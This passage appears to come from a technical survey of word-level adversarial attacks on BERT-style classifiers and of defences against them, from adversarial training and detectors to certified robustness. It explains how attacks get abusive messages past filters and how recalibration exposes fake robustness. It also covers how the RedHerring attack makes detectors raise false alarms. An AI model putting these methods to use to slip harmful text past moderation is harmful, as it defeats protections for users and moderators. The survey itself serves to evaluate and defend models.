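| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The benchmark includes its automatically generated word-level texts because they had already fooled three models based on BERT and RoBERTa, so the low scores don't mean that the tested models fail on half of all slightly reworded texts. For example, if one original text in ten yields an example that survives the filters, and a new model gets 35% of these examples wrong, the benchmark has demonstrated failures on 3.5% of the original texts.

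Researchers have also used AdvGLUE to test large language models. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) reports attack success rates between 18.0% and 39.9% on the benchmark's five tasks. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests compressed language models on a successor called AdvGLUE++. AdvGLUE's word-level texts come from attacks on BERT-like models, so doing well on them doesn't show that a newer model would resist an attack aimed at it.

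### Is BERT robust after all?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is "a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests", and Wang, Bao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about pretrained models in general. Morris and colleagues are more careful, calling models relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the rules preserve meaning and grammar, but leaving open how robust BERT is to faithful paraphrases of whole sentences. Their results are hard to reconcile with the impression the TextFooler paper leaves, that BERT gets almost everything wrong after a few harmless synonym swaps.

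But a model that fails on 5% to 15% of texts after a harmless word swap still has a weakness. For someone trying to get past a filter, one success may be enough. If each message independently has a 10% chance of having a version that works, the chance that at least one of 20 messages does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Hauser and colleagues write that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis would be worth far more than 80% to 90% with nonsense.

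The strict rules also exclude some good swaps. In one of the ten MR sentences, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT went from 99% confidence in "negative" to 87% in "positive". Many readers would accept that change. TFAdjusted failed on this sentence, so one of its rules must have excluded the swap. Workers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted other swaps that scored below TFAdjusted's thresholds. Raising a threshold removes both bad and good examples, and the lower success rate can't show how many of each were removed.

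A failed attack doesn't prove a text is safe. The greedy search missed examples that the genetic search found under identical rules, and BAE failed almost completely against a model that TextFooler could still fool. Ruling out adversarial examples for a text requires checking every allowed combination of swaps or proving that none of them works.

These arguments all concern swaps that preserve meaning. For measuring how often the model gets the class wrong, the strict rules exclude far too many examples. In the study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, most of the reviews that kept their sentiment after TextFooler altered them would probably fail TFAdjusted's rules, but the classifier still misclassified them.

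The rates measured under strict rules are therefore rough estimates with errors in both directions. They include some changes that a careful reader would reject, and they omit good swaps that the rules excluded or the search missed. They support the claim that BERT resists most close synonym swaps that current attacks can find, but they don't measure how often the model fails on clumsy changes that leave the text's class intact.

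TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends using human judgements to set thresholds. This makes the thresholds less arbitrary, but researchers still have to decide how much agreement to require.

### Does an adversarial example have to read naturally?

Many papers require adversarial examples to be imperceptible, but any word swap is visible. Morris distinguishes two alternatives. The altered text can look almost the same as the original, for example with a small typo, or it can mean the same, with a synonym in place of the original word.

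*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that practical attacks must be grammatical and preserve the original text's meaning. People and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so an attack that relies on these errors would have trouble with a real system. The survey accepts such examples only for making models more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also calls imperceptibility necessary, but measures it with automatic scores because human judgements are slow and expensive. Wang, Bao and colleagues add that unnatural texts are a poor basis for judging a model because they are unlikely to occur in practice.

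The requirement makes most sense when the attacker has to persuade the people who read the text, as with fake news.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject imperceptibility as a general rule for security research. They point out that researchers use adversarial examples to expose security problems, evaluate robustness, explain a model's decisions and improve training. Researchers often claim to be exposing security problems while following rules that suit the other purposes. Someone who wants to post an abusive message needs to get it past the filter with its meaning intact, and has no reason to care whether it looks edited. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries, and treat small changes and good grammar as secondary. They acknowledge that spam and fake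 news work better when they are fluent.

One study tested four word-level attacks against BERT on ten datasets of fake news, fake reviews, abusive messages, spam and sensitive documents. The attacks had access only to BERT's decisions, not its confidence scores. On the two spam datasets, no word-level attack succeeded on more than 2.2% of texts. On abusive messages, success rates ranged from 10% to 67%. The low rates on spam don't prove that spam filters are safe, because most of these attacks normally use confidence scores to choose their words.

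People also rated whether the successful texts still carried the harmful meaning, on a scale where 2 is the best possible score:

| Attack | Fake reviews | Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| SememePSO | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Chen and colleagues' own attack | 1.78 | 1.98 |

Chen and colleagues' attack makes crude, visible edits instead of replacing words with synonyms. It added more grammatical errors than the other attacks, but the abusive messages kept their meaning almost perfectly. Abusive language often depends on particular words, so replacing them with synonyms can destroy the message. Someone sending abuse may therefore do better with an attack that leaves the words recognisable than with one that substitutes normal-looking words.

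Naturalness also matters little when readers cooperate with the sender, as in the pirated-document example from Morris and colleagues.

Whether an example must read naturally therefore depends on its purpose:

| Purpose | What the text has to keep | Must it read naturally? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade people with fake news or reviews | The message and its credibility | Yes |
| Get an abusive message past a filter | The abusive meaning | No |
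| Share a pirated document | The usable content | No |
| Measure how a model handles ordinary writing | The correct class, in words people might use | Yes |

The last row covers most of the experiments on synonym attacks, which test film reviews, news topics and entailment. Chen and colleagues doubt that real attackers would use these methods, which require hundreds of queries and some knowledge of language processing, but consider them useful for evaluating models if the examples are good. TFAdjusted's success rates are more informative than TextFooler's for that purpose. Neither attack's rates are a good guide to how often an abuse filter would fail, because a real attacker can break rules that both attacks follow.

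## Are the robustness gains reported for defended models real?

A defence can lower an attack's success rate by correcting the model's mistakes or by making them harder for that attack to find, and the published score can look the same either way. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% by adjusting its confidence scores, without changing any of its predictions.

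### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train the model on attacks. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed alteration of each text:

min_θ E_x [ max L(x̃, θ) ], with the maximum taken over all x̃ in A(x),

where E_x is the average over the training texts and A(x) is the set of allowed alterations of x. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Following the formula exactly would mean running a full attack on every text each time the parameters change. TextFooler needs over a thousand queries for an average IMDB review, so developers take shortcuts.

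The simplest shortcut is to attack the finished model once, add the successful examples to the training data with their original labels, and train again. The new model may have weaknesses that those examples don't cover.

Other methods, including the widely used PGD and FreeLB, alter the word vectors instead of the words. Vectors can change in small steps, so these methods can use gradients to find the change that raises the loss most, without searching through candidate words. But an altered vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker could type. ASCC reduces this problem by allowing only weighted averages of the vectors of a word's synonyms.

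Studies disagree on whether adding adversarial examples to the training data makes models more robust. Jin and colleagues reported that it did, while Alzantot and colleagues found no effect. Morris and colleagues tested this by attacking all 9,595 MR training sentences. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and TFAdjusted, their stricter version, produced 825. They trained BERT on the original data alone and with each set of examples added, five times each from different random starting points, and then attacked the new models. Neither set of examples changed robustness significantly.

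Robustness varied widely between training runs, and even between stages of the same run. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. The 825 stricter examples enlarged the training set by less than 9%, so they may have been too few to matter.

More adversarial training examples don't always help, though. Hauser and colleagues added 103,026 TextFooler examples to the AG News training data and 179,335 to Yelp's. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. They suspect the Yelp examples were less useful for training because TextFooler had needed to change fewer words. Generating new examples throughout training lowered the success rate to 34.5% on AG News and 59.5% on Yelp, but it increased the training time on AG News from 19 minutes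 to 160 hours.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* reports that adversarial training barely raised accuracy under attack by TextFooler, from 4.8% to 5.7% on SST-2, from 10.7% to 11.3% on MR and from 18.2% to 19.1% on AG News. On SST-2, it lowered accuracy under a character-level attack from 18.6% to 10.1%.

Invalid examples may be part of the problem. When TextFooler changes "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and the developer keeps the original label, the model learns from a wrong label. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary text, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. The differences were small but consistent with this explanation.

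### Random synonyms and voting

Hauser and colleagues also tried a faster defence that doesn't run an attack during training. For each batch of training texts, they use gradients to find the most influential words, up to 40% of each text, and replace them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. They favour less similar neighbours because attacks tend to choose those. The model then trains on both the original and altered texts. On AG News this took five and a half hours.

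When the trained model has to classify a text, their system makes eight copies and replaces 40% of the words in each at random, leaving out stop words. It adds up the model's logits, the raw class scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and chooses the class with the highest total. The results against TextFooler were:

| Defence | Attack success, AG News | Attack success, Yelp | Clean accuracy, AG News | Clean accuracy, Yelp |
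|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Random synonyms in training | 52.4% | 29.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| Random synonyms and voting | 3.9% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

The gain from training with random synonyms seems to be real, at least against TextFooler, which attacked the retrained model directly. The gain also held under stricter similarity requirements. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.90, the training cut the attack's success rate on Yelp from 11.1% to 2.9%.

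The defence took its synonyms from the same embeddings as TextFooler and used the same similarity threshold. When Hauser and colleagues tested PWWS and BERT-Attack, they also restricted those attacks to words above this threshold. The tests therefore don't show how well the model would handle substitutes it wasn't trained on.

The figures for voting are much weaker evidence. TextFooler attacked the retrained model without voting, and the researchers then applied voting to the finished examples. TextFooler stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so its examples often fool the model only narrowly, and a few random changes can restore the correct answer. Hiding 5% of the tokens at random reversed about 63% of the successful attacks on AG News.

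A real attacker would query the whole system and keep changing words until the vote produced the wrong label. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an attacker can't avoid the voting step. They expect the system to remain hard to attack, because random copies make it difficult to find the right words to replace, but they didn't test this.

A defense can be much less effective when the attack is able to adapt to it. Wang, Bao and colleagues' anomaly detector, for example, stopped far fewer attacks when TextFooler could search for texts that the detector would not flag.

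*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* presents ATINTER, a defence that uses a language model to rewrite each text before it reaches the classifier. The rewriter is trained on pairs of altered and original texts, including the intermediate versions that TextFooler produces before it finds one that fools the classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2 and from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

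This was apparently a fairer test than the one for voting. The attacks needed more queries per text with the rewriter in place, which suggests that they attacked the rewriter and classifier together. But the rewriter was trained only on TextFooler's alterations, and it hardly helped against BAE on SST-2, where accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.2%. The paper also warns that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, but does not explore this.

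### Hiding the confidence signal

Raina and colleagues created an apparent defence by changing a setting called the temperature, T, when the model converts its logits into probabilities:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T),

where l_c is the logit of class c. The usual temperature is 1. A lower one pushes the confidence in the predicted class towards 100%, and a higher one brings the classes closer to equal probability. The class with the largest logit stays the same at any temperature, so the model's prediction never changes.

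TextFooler relies on small changes in confidence to rank words and choose replacements. Take the invented review from earlier, "The plot is dull and the acting feels wooden", and suppose the logit for "negative" exceeds the logit for "positive" by the gap shown here:

| Text | Gap between logits | Confidence in "negative", T = 1 | Confidence in "negative", T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 96% | 100% |
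| Without "dull" | 0.45 | 61% | 100% |
| Without "wooden" | 1.05 | 74% | 100% |
| "drab" for "dull" | 0.90 | 71% | 100% |
| "drab" for "dull", "rigid" for "wooden" | −0.12 | 47% | 0.0006% |

With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)). At a temperature of 0.01, the confidence without "dull" differs from 1 by about 3 parts in 10²⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Deleting "dull" or "wooden" therefore appears to make no difference, so TextFooler has no basis for replacing these words first. The confidence also doesn't show that "drab" has brought the attack closer to success. Yet the last version in the table fools the model at both temperatures.

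Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings before and after they lowered the temperature. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. They attribute the low correlation to a noisy signal. In a two-class task, rounding is probably the main cause, because without rounding, changing the temperature can't reverse the order of two confidences.

The main experiments used DeBERTa on MR, which the paper calls Rotten Tomatoes. Lowering the temperature made the model look about three times as robust to TextFooler, and on AG News it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. Raising the temperature can also disrupt an attack, by making all the confidences nearly equal. This had little effect on Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy rose only to 21.0%, but on AG News accuracy rose to 59.2%.

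### How training can do this by accident

A developer can produce the same effect without changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that had shown promising results for images. Their text version averaged 99.97% confidence in its predictions and was 56.5% accurate under the TextFooler attack.

Raina and colleagues traced DDi-AT's overconfidence to gradient normalisation. DDi-AT rescales every gradient to the same length before using it to update the model's parameters, whereas standard training leaves gradients unchanged or shortens only the very long ones. When they switched DDi-AT to shortening only long gradients, its average confidence fell to 97.2%, about the same as the undefended model's.

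A likely reason is that normalisation gives texts the model already classifies correctly as much influence as those it gets wrong, so training keeps pushing the logits apart after there is little left to learn. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary, non-adversarial training had a similar effect, raising DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%.

### What remains after recalibration

An attacker can undo the effect by choosing a new temperature. Raina and colleagues' basic method uses the model's logits for a set of labelled texts to find the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability. They run the attack on a copy of the model with this temperature, then test the resulting examples on the original. Both versions make the same predictions, so any example that fools the copy also fools the original.

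These are the accuracies on Rotten Tomatoes:

| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | PWWS | PWWS, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Lower temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Gradient normalisation only | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

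Nearly all the apparent gains disappeared. PGD kept an advantage of about five points against PWWS but none against TextFooler. PGD without gradient normalisation scored 19.9% against TextFooler and 26.7% against PWWS. Recalibration hardly changed either figure, so PGD's small benefit seems real.

Adversarial training again looked better on AG News than on Rotten Tomatoes. Against TextFooler, the versions of PGD, FreeLB and ASCC without gradient normalisation scored between 44.1% and 49.8% on AG News, compared with 31.6% for the undefended model. Someone who tested only on Rotten Tomatoes would conclude that these methods barely help.

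Without recalibration, researchers can also choose the weaker defence. Raina and colleagues tried DDi-AT with different numbers of steps in the inner attack. With three steps, accuracy under PWWS was 61.1% before recalibration and 23.1% afterwards. With seven steps, it was 40.1% before and 31.2% afterwards. Recalibration reversed the ranking, although some of the scores varied widely between training runs.

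The basic method works less well when a model is underconfident. For these models, Raina and colleagues search a separate set of texts for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%, but the search takes much longer and requires many more queries.

Testing a defended model on examples that fooled another model can overstate its robustness. DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5% on TextFooler examples from the undefended model, far above the 18.4% the researchers found by recalibrating. Those examples exploited the undefended model's mistakes, and DDi-AT makes different ones.

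Some attackers lack the information to recalibrate, because a service that reports every confidence as 100% hides the differences between the logits. But an attack that uses only predicted labels, like the one by Maheshwary and colleagues, works equally well at every temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore offers roughly the same protection as not publishing the scores.

Raina and colleagues did get a modest real gain from one change, raising the temperature to 200 during training. This brings the class probabilities closer together, so the model has to separate its logits more to reduce the loss. They suggest that this makes it harder for an attack to change the predicted class, but leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

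With gradient normalisation and recalibration in both cases, high-temperature training raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell by one point. The attacks used TextAttack's default rules, so some examples probably changed the sentiment of the review. We therefore can't assume that the eight-point gain under TextFooler would hold on texts whose correct label stayed the same.

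### Rare words give many attacks away

Some defences leave the classifier alone and try to detect altered texts. Many attacks make this easier because they share TextFooler's tendency to replace common words with rare ones. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the words occurred in the training data and found these medians:

| Attack | AG News, removed | AG News, inserted | Yelp, removed | Yelp, inserted |
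|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

BERT-Attack is the exception. Hauser and colleagues think its loose rules let it find common words that mislead the model, while the other attacks are limited to replacements closer in meaning and end up with words that are rare in the model's training data.

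The replacements also tend to be words more typical of a wrong class. On AG News, 67% of the words TextFooler removed had their highest relative frequency in stories of the correct class, compared with 25% of the words it inserted. Such swaps would mislead even a classifier that only counted words.

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) detects attacks by replacing each rare word in a text with a more common synonym and running the classifier on both versions (Rusert, 2025, *RedHerring Attack*). It flags the original text if confidence in the class first predicted falls by more than a set amount, which was 0.05 in Rusert's experiments. For example, if changing "drab" back to "dull" lowers the confidence in "positive" from 53% to 20%, FGWS reports an attack.

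*RTD-Guard* (2026) looks for words that don't fit their context, whether or not they are rare. It uses ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model that learned by examining texts in which another network had replaced some of the words and deciding which words were original. For each new text, the detector

1. estimates how likely it is that each token is a replacement,
2. hides the five most suspicious tokens,
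3. queries the classifier with and without those tokens, and
4. flags the text if the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

An attack on one sports story made the classifier label it "science/technology" with 63% confidence. After the detector hid the suspicious words, the classifier labeled it "sports" with 98% confidence. The detector needs no adversarial examples for training and only two queries per text.

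The paper compares detectors by the share of adversarial examples they catch when they also flag 10% of unaltered texts:

| Attack | FGWS, AG News | RTD-Guard, AG News | FGWS, Yelp | RTD-Guard, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.4% | 98.9% |
| TFAdjusted | 64.1% | 100% | 79.7% | 100% |

FGWS does badly against BAE even though BAE inserts very rare words. This may be because some of these words are fragments such as "liest", which have no common synonym for FGWS to substitute.

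Flagging 10% of ordinary texts would be a serious drawback in practice. If altered texts were rare, most of the flagged texts would be genuine, as would most of those that suspicious human readers flagged.

Like the voting experiment, this test applied a defence to finished examples, which had been created to fool an undefended BERT model and weren't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who could query the detector might choose words that ELECTRA rates as plausible, or keep changing the text until hiding five tokens no longer had much effect. The high detection rates don't show how often such an attacker would fail.

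### Making a detector raise false alarms

Rusert tested an attack, RedHerring, that targets the detector. It is meant to make the detector report an attack while the classifier still gives the correct answer. A moderator who sees this repeatedly may stop trusting the detector.

RedHerring finds the word whose removal most lowers the classifier's confidence and uses BERT to suggest a word to insert next to it. It looks for an insertion that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's prediction, and tries another position if it finds none. Because RedHerring adds words, its texts are not word-level adversarial examples in the strict sense, but they show how unreliable detectors can be under direct attack.

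Rusert tested FGWS and two other detectors against the RedHerring attack. WDR removes each word in turn and examines how the classifier's output changes, while UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the input and checks whether the prediction changes. Across four datasets, detection accuracy fell by an average of 62 points for FGWS and 39 points each for WDR and UAPAD. The classifiers became slightly more accurate because RedHerring rejected any insertion that made them misclassify the text.

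Even before the attack, FGWS wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of unaltered AG News stories, depending on the classifier it was protecting. After the attack, it flagged 61% to 69% of them.

Rusert counts each of these flags as an error, although a program had altered the texts. They are errors if the detector is meant to find texts that fool the classifier, but not if it is meant to find any text that a program has edited.

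Three people also looked at each text alongside the classifier's and detector's outputs and judged whether an attack was taking place. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the texts altered by PWWS and 87% of the unaltered ones. There were only 40 texts of each kind, but the results support Rusert's claim that RedHerring can undermine trust in a detector.

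Rusert reduced the problem considerably by making the detector's decision depend on the classifier's confidence, which ordinary attacks often leave low and RedHerring usually doesn't. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9 on AG News, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. But an attacker could respond by continuing to alter a text until the classifier was confidently wrong.

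Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less. When Rusert ran the attack again on Rotten Tomatoes, the retrained detector was right only 12% to 16% of the time, compared with 3% to 11% before. Training on texts from an earlier attack had not prepared it for a new search, and the simplest kind of adversarial training has the same weakness.

### Would a detector catch a natural example?

A detector that relies on word rarity has little to detect when an attack uses common words. In the film review where changing "film" to "films" fooled BERT, "films" is a common word, so FGWS would probably leave it unchanged. BERT-Attack's replacements on Yelp are also nearly as common as the words they replace, though many of them change the meaning.

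The comparison using TFAdjusted, whose stricter rules are meant to preserve meaning and grammar, comes closest to a test on natural examples. FGWS caught fewer TFAdjusted examples than TextFooler examples on both AG News and Yelp. RTD-Guard caught all the TFAdjusted examples on those two datasets at the 10% false-alarm rate, and 96.3% on IMDB.

These figures don't prove that RTD-Guard would catch a swap that reads naturally. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often puts words into the wrong form. ELECTRA was trained to detect words that don't fit their context, so it should be good at finding such errors. It should be less likely to flag "films" in a grammatical sentence.

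RTD-Guard might still flag the film review, because it always hides five tokens and BERT may be only narrowly wrong. But the review has ten words, and hiding half the words of a genuine review that short could also change the classifier's answer. The three datasets in the RTD-Guard experiments have median lengths of 44 to 161 words, so they give little indication of how often this would happen with single sentences.

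A better test would use examples that readers have judged natural and correctly labelled, and would let the attacker query the detector while searching for examples. Without such a test, a high detection rate may mostly reflect how odd the replacement words are.

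## What does a proof of robustness to word changes guarantee?

A failed attack may have missed the texts that would have fooled the model. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a small sentiment classifier to resist an attack that makes typos. It classified 74.9% of test sentences correctly under that attack. But when they tried every version of each sentence with up to three typos, the classifier got all the versions right for only 25.8% of the sentences. With up to three synonym swaps, the gap was much smaller, with 76.8% correct under attack and 74.6% when every version was tried. The attack had fewer versions of a sentence to search there, at most 5,136 compared with 1.4 million for typos.

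Trying every version soon becomes impossible. Ten words with five options each, counting the original, give 5¹⁰ versions, or about 9.8 million. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word and calculated that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions.

A certificate is a proof that covers all these versions without listing them. If S(x) is the set of texts that the allowed substitutions can produce from x, and y is the correct label, the proof establishes that

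f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which such a proof succeeds. The share of texts on which the model is truly robust lies between certified accuracy and the model's accuracy under an attack that uses the same substitutions.

### A worst case without trying every text

The proof is easy for a classifier that gives each word a fixed score, adds up the scores and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Take the review from earlier, "The plot is dull and the acting feels wooden", with these invented scores and a score of zero for the remaining words:

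| Word | Options and scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| plot | plot 0.1, story 0.3 | 0.3 |
| dull | dull −2.0, bland −1.4, drab −1.1 | −1.1 |
| acting | acting 0.2, performance 0.4 | 0.4 |
| feels | feels −0.1, seems −0.2 | −0.1 |
| wooden | wooden −1.2, stiff −0.8, rigid −0.6 | −0.6 |

The original review scores −3.0. An attacker who wants a positive answer has one best option, which is to pick the highest-scoring word at each position, and this raises the total to −1.1. Because that is still below zero, the classifier labels all 72 versions of the review negative. The proof needed only 12 scores. For ten words with five options each, 50 scores would be enough to check all 9.8 million versions.

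### Carrying the bounds through a network

In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so picking the worst option for each word separately no longer works. Both Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit could take:

1. For each position in the text, find the lowest and highest value of every vector coordinate among the allowed words.
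2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the highest possible sum by using the highest input where the weight is positive and the lowest where it is negative. Do the reverse for the lowest sum.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Issue a certificate if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

Step 2 repeats the calculation from the film review for every unit. The resulting ranges always contain every possible value, but they can be much too wide because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a value h lies between 0 and 1, two units copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

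Each later layer inflates these ranges further. If each layer doubled their width, the 12 layers of the smaller BERT would multiply it by 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds on BERT were too loose to give any usable result.

Training can tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues trained networks to reduce the upper limit on their worst-case loss along with the ordinary loss. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

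| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of robust reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% for the network trained with interval bounds, but it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained on random swaps. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that the proof method is weak. Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

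### Certifying a vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem of depth by treating the model as a black box. Its method, a form of randomised smoothing, turns any classifier into a voting system much like the one Hauser and colleagues tested. It makes copies of the text, replaces every word in each copy with a random member of its pool of up to 100 related words, and chooses the class the classifier predicts most often across the copies.

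If an attacker changes "dull" to "drab", the two words' pools largely overlap, so the system draws mostly the same random copies as before and the vote can't shift far. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its pool that word i has in common with any allowed substitute. Changing the text can then move the vote share of any class by at most

Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The text gets a certificate if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than 2Q. Suppose the vote is 95% to 5%, and the attacker can change two words. The first word's pool overlaps with those of its substitutes by at least 0.9, and the second's by at least 0.8. Q is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the lead of 0.90 exceeds 2Q, which is 0.56. If both overlaps were 0.7, 2Q would be 1.02 and the proof would fail.

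Computing the true vote shares would require running the classifier on every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues estimate them from a sample and apply a statistical test at the 1% level. A text that doesn't meet the condition therefore has up to a 1% chance of being certified anyway. The certificate also covers only the voting system, so the underlying classifier has no guarantee when deployed without the vote.

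With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. With a convolutional network it reached 81.16% on IMDB but only 24.92% on Amazon reviews, though this still beat the interval methods, which managed 14.00% at best. The size of the pools matters a great deal:

| Largest pool size | Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
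| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger pools overlap more, which makes the vote steadier, but they also fill the random copies with words that have little to do with the original. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for this and finds that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness rose. The paper reports that its own smoothing method beats competing methods, with a certified accuracy of 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB. However, the IMDB figure is well below the one Ye and colleagues published for SAFER, so certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare.

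### The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train models to react less to changes in the word vectors. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor method extends the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) of Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. In GBM, M_ij is a limit on how steeply output i can change with input coordinate j. S-GBT adds T_ijk, a limit on how fast that slope can itself change. If an alteration moves coordinate j by δ_j, output i moves by at most

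Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

If two classes' scores are 1.0 apart and neither can move by more than 0.4, their order can't change, so the formula can in principle certify a text. For a given M, the second term can only loosen the certificate, although the paper says that it makes the certificate tighter. M limits the slope everywhere in the allowed region, so the first sum is already a valid limit, and the second sum is never negative. Penalising T might still help during training.

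Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT on a convolutional network (CNN) and a BiLSTM, an older type of recurrent network, using IMDB and the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers. They didn't test a transformer. The highest "certified robust accuracy" they claim, 90.7%, is the CNN's accuracy on Yahoo under the SememePSO attack. It doesn't measure how many predictions were proven robust, and their results include no certified accuracies.

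The comparison with GBM is also unfair. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, while Bouri and Saoud attacked randomly chosen test texts, and the new paper reprints the older figures unchanged. Multiplying the S-GBT figures by clean accuracy puts both on the same footing:

| Model and dataset | S-GBT, clean accuracy | S-GBT under SememePSO, as published | S-GBT under SememePSO, share of all texts | GBM under SememePSO |
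|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| CNN, Yahoo | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

The published gain of 23.4 points for the CNN on Yahoo becomes a loss of about 10 points. S-GBT also does worse than GBM under the other two attacks, PWWS and Genetic, for both models and both datasets.

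### How far certificates reach for transformers

Proofs that don't rely on voting still work only for small transformers. The hard part is attention, where the network multiplies two values that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used the same limit of the two. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of both limits, which is also a valid limit, and search for the weights that give the strongest proof.

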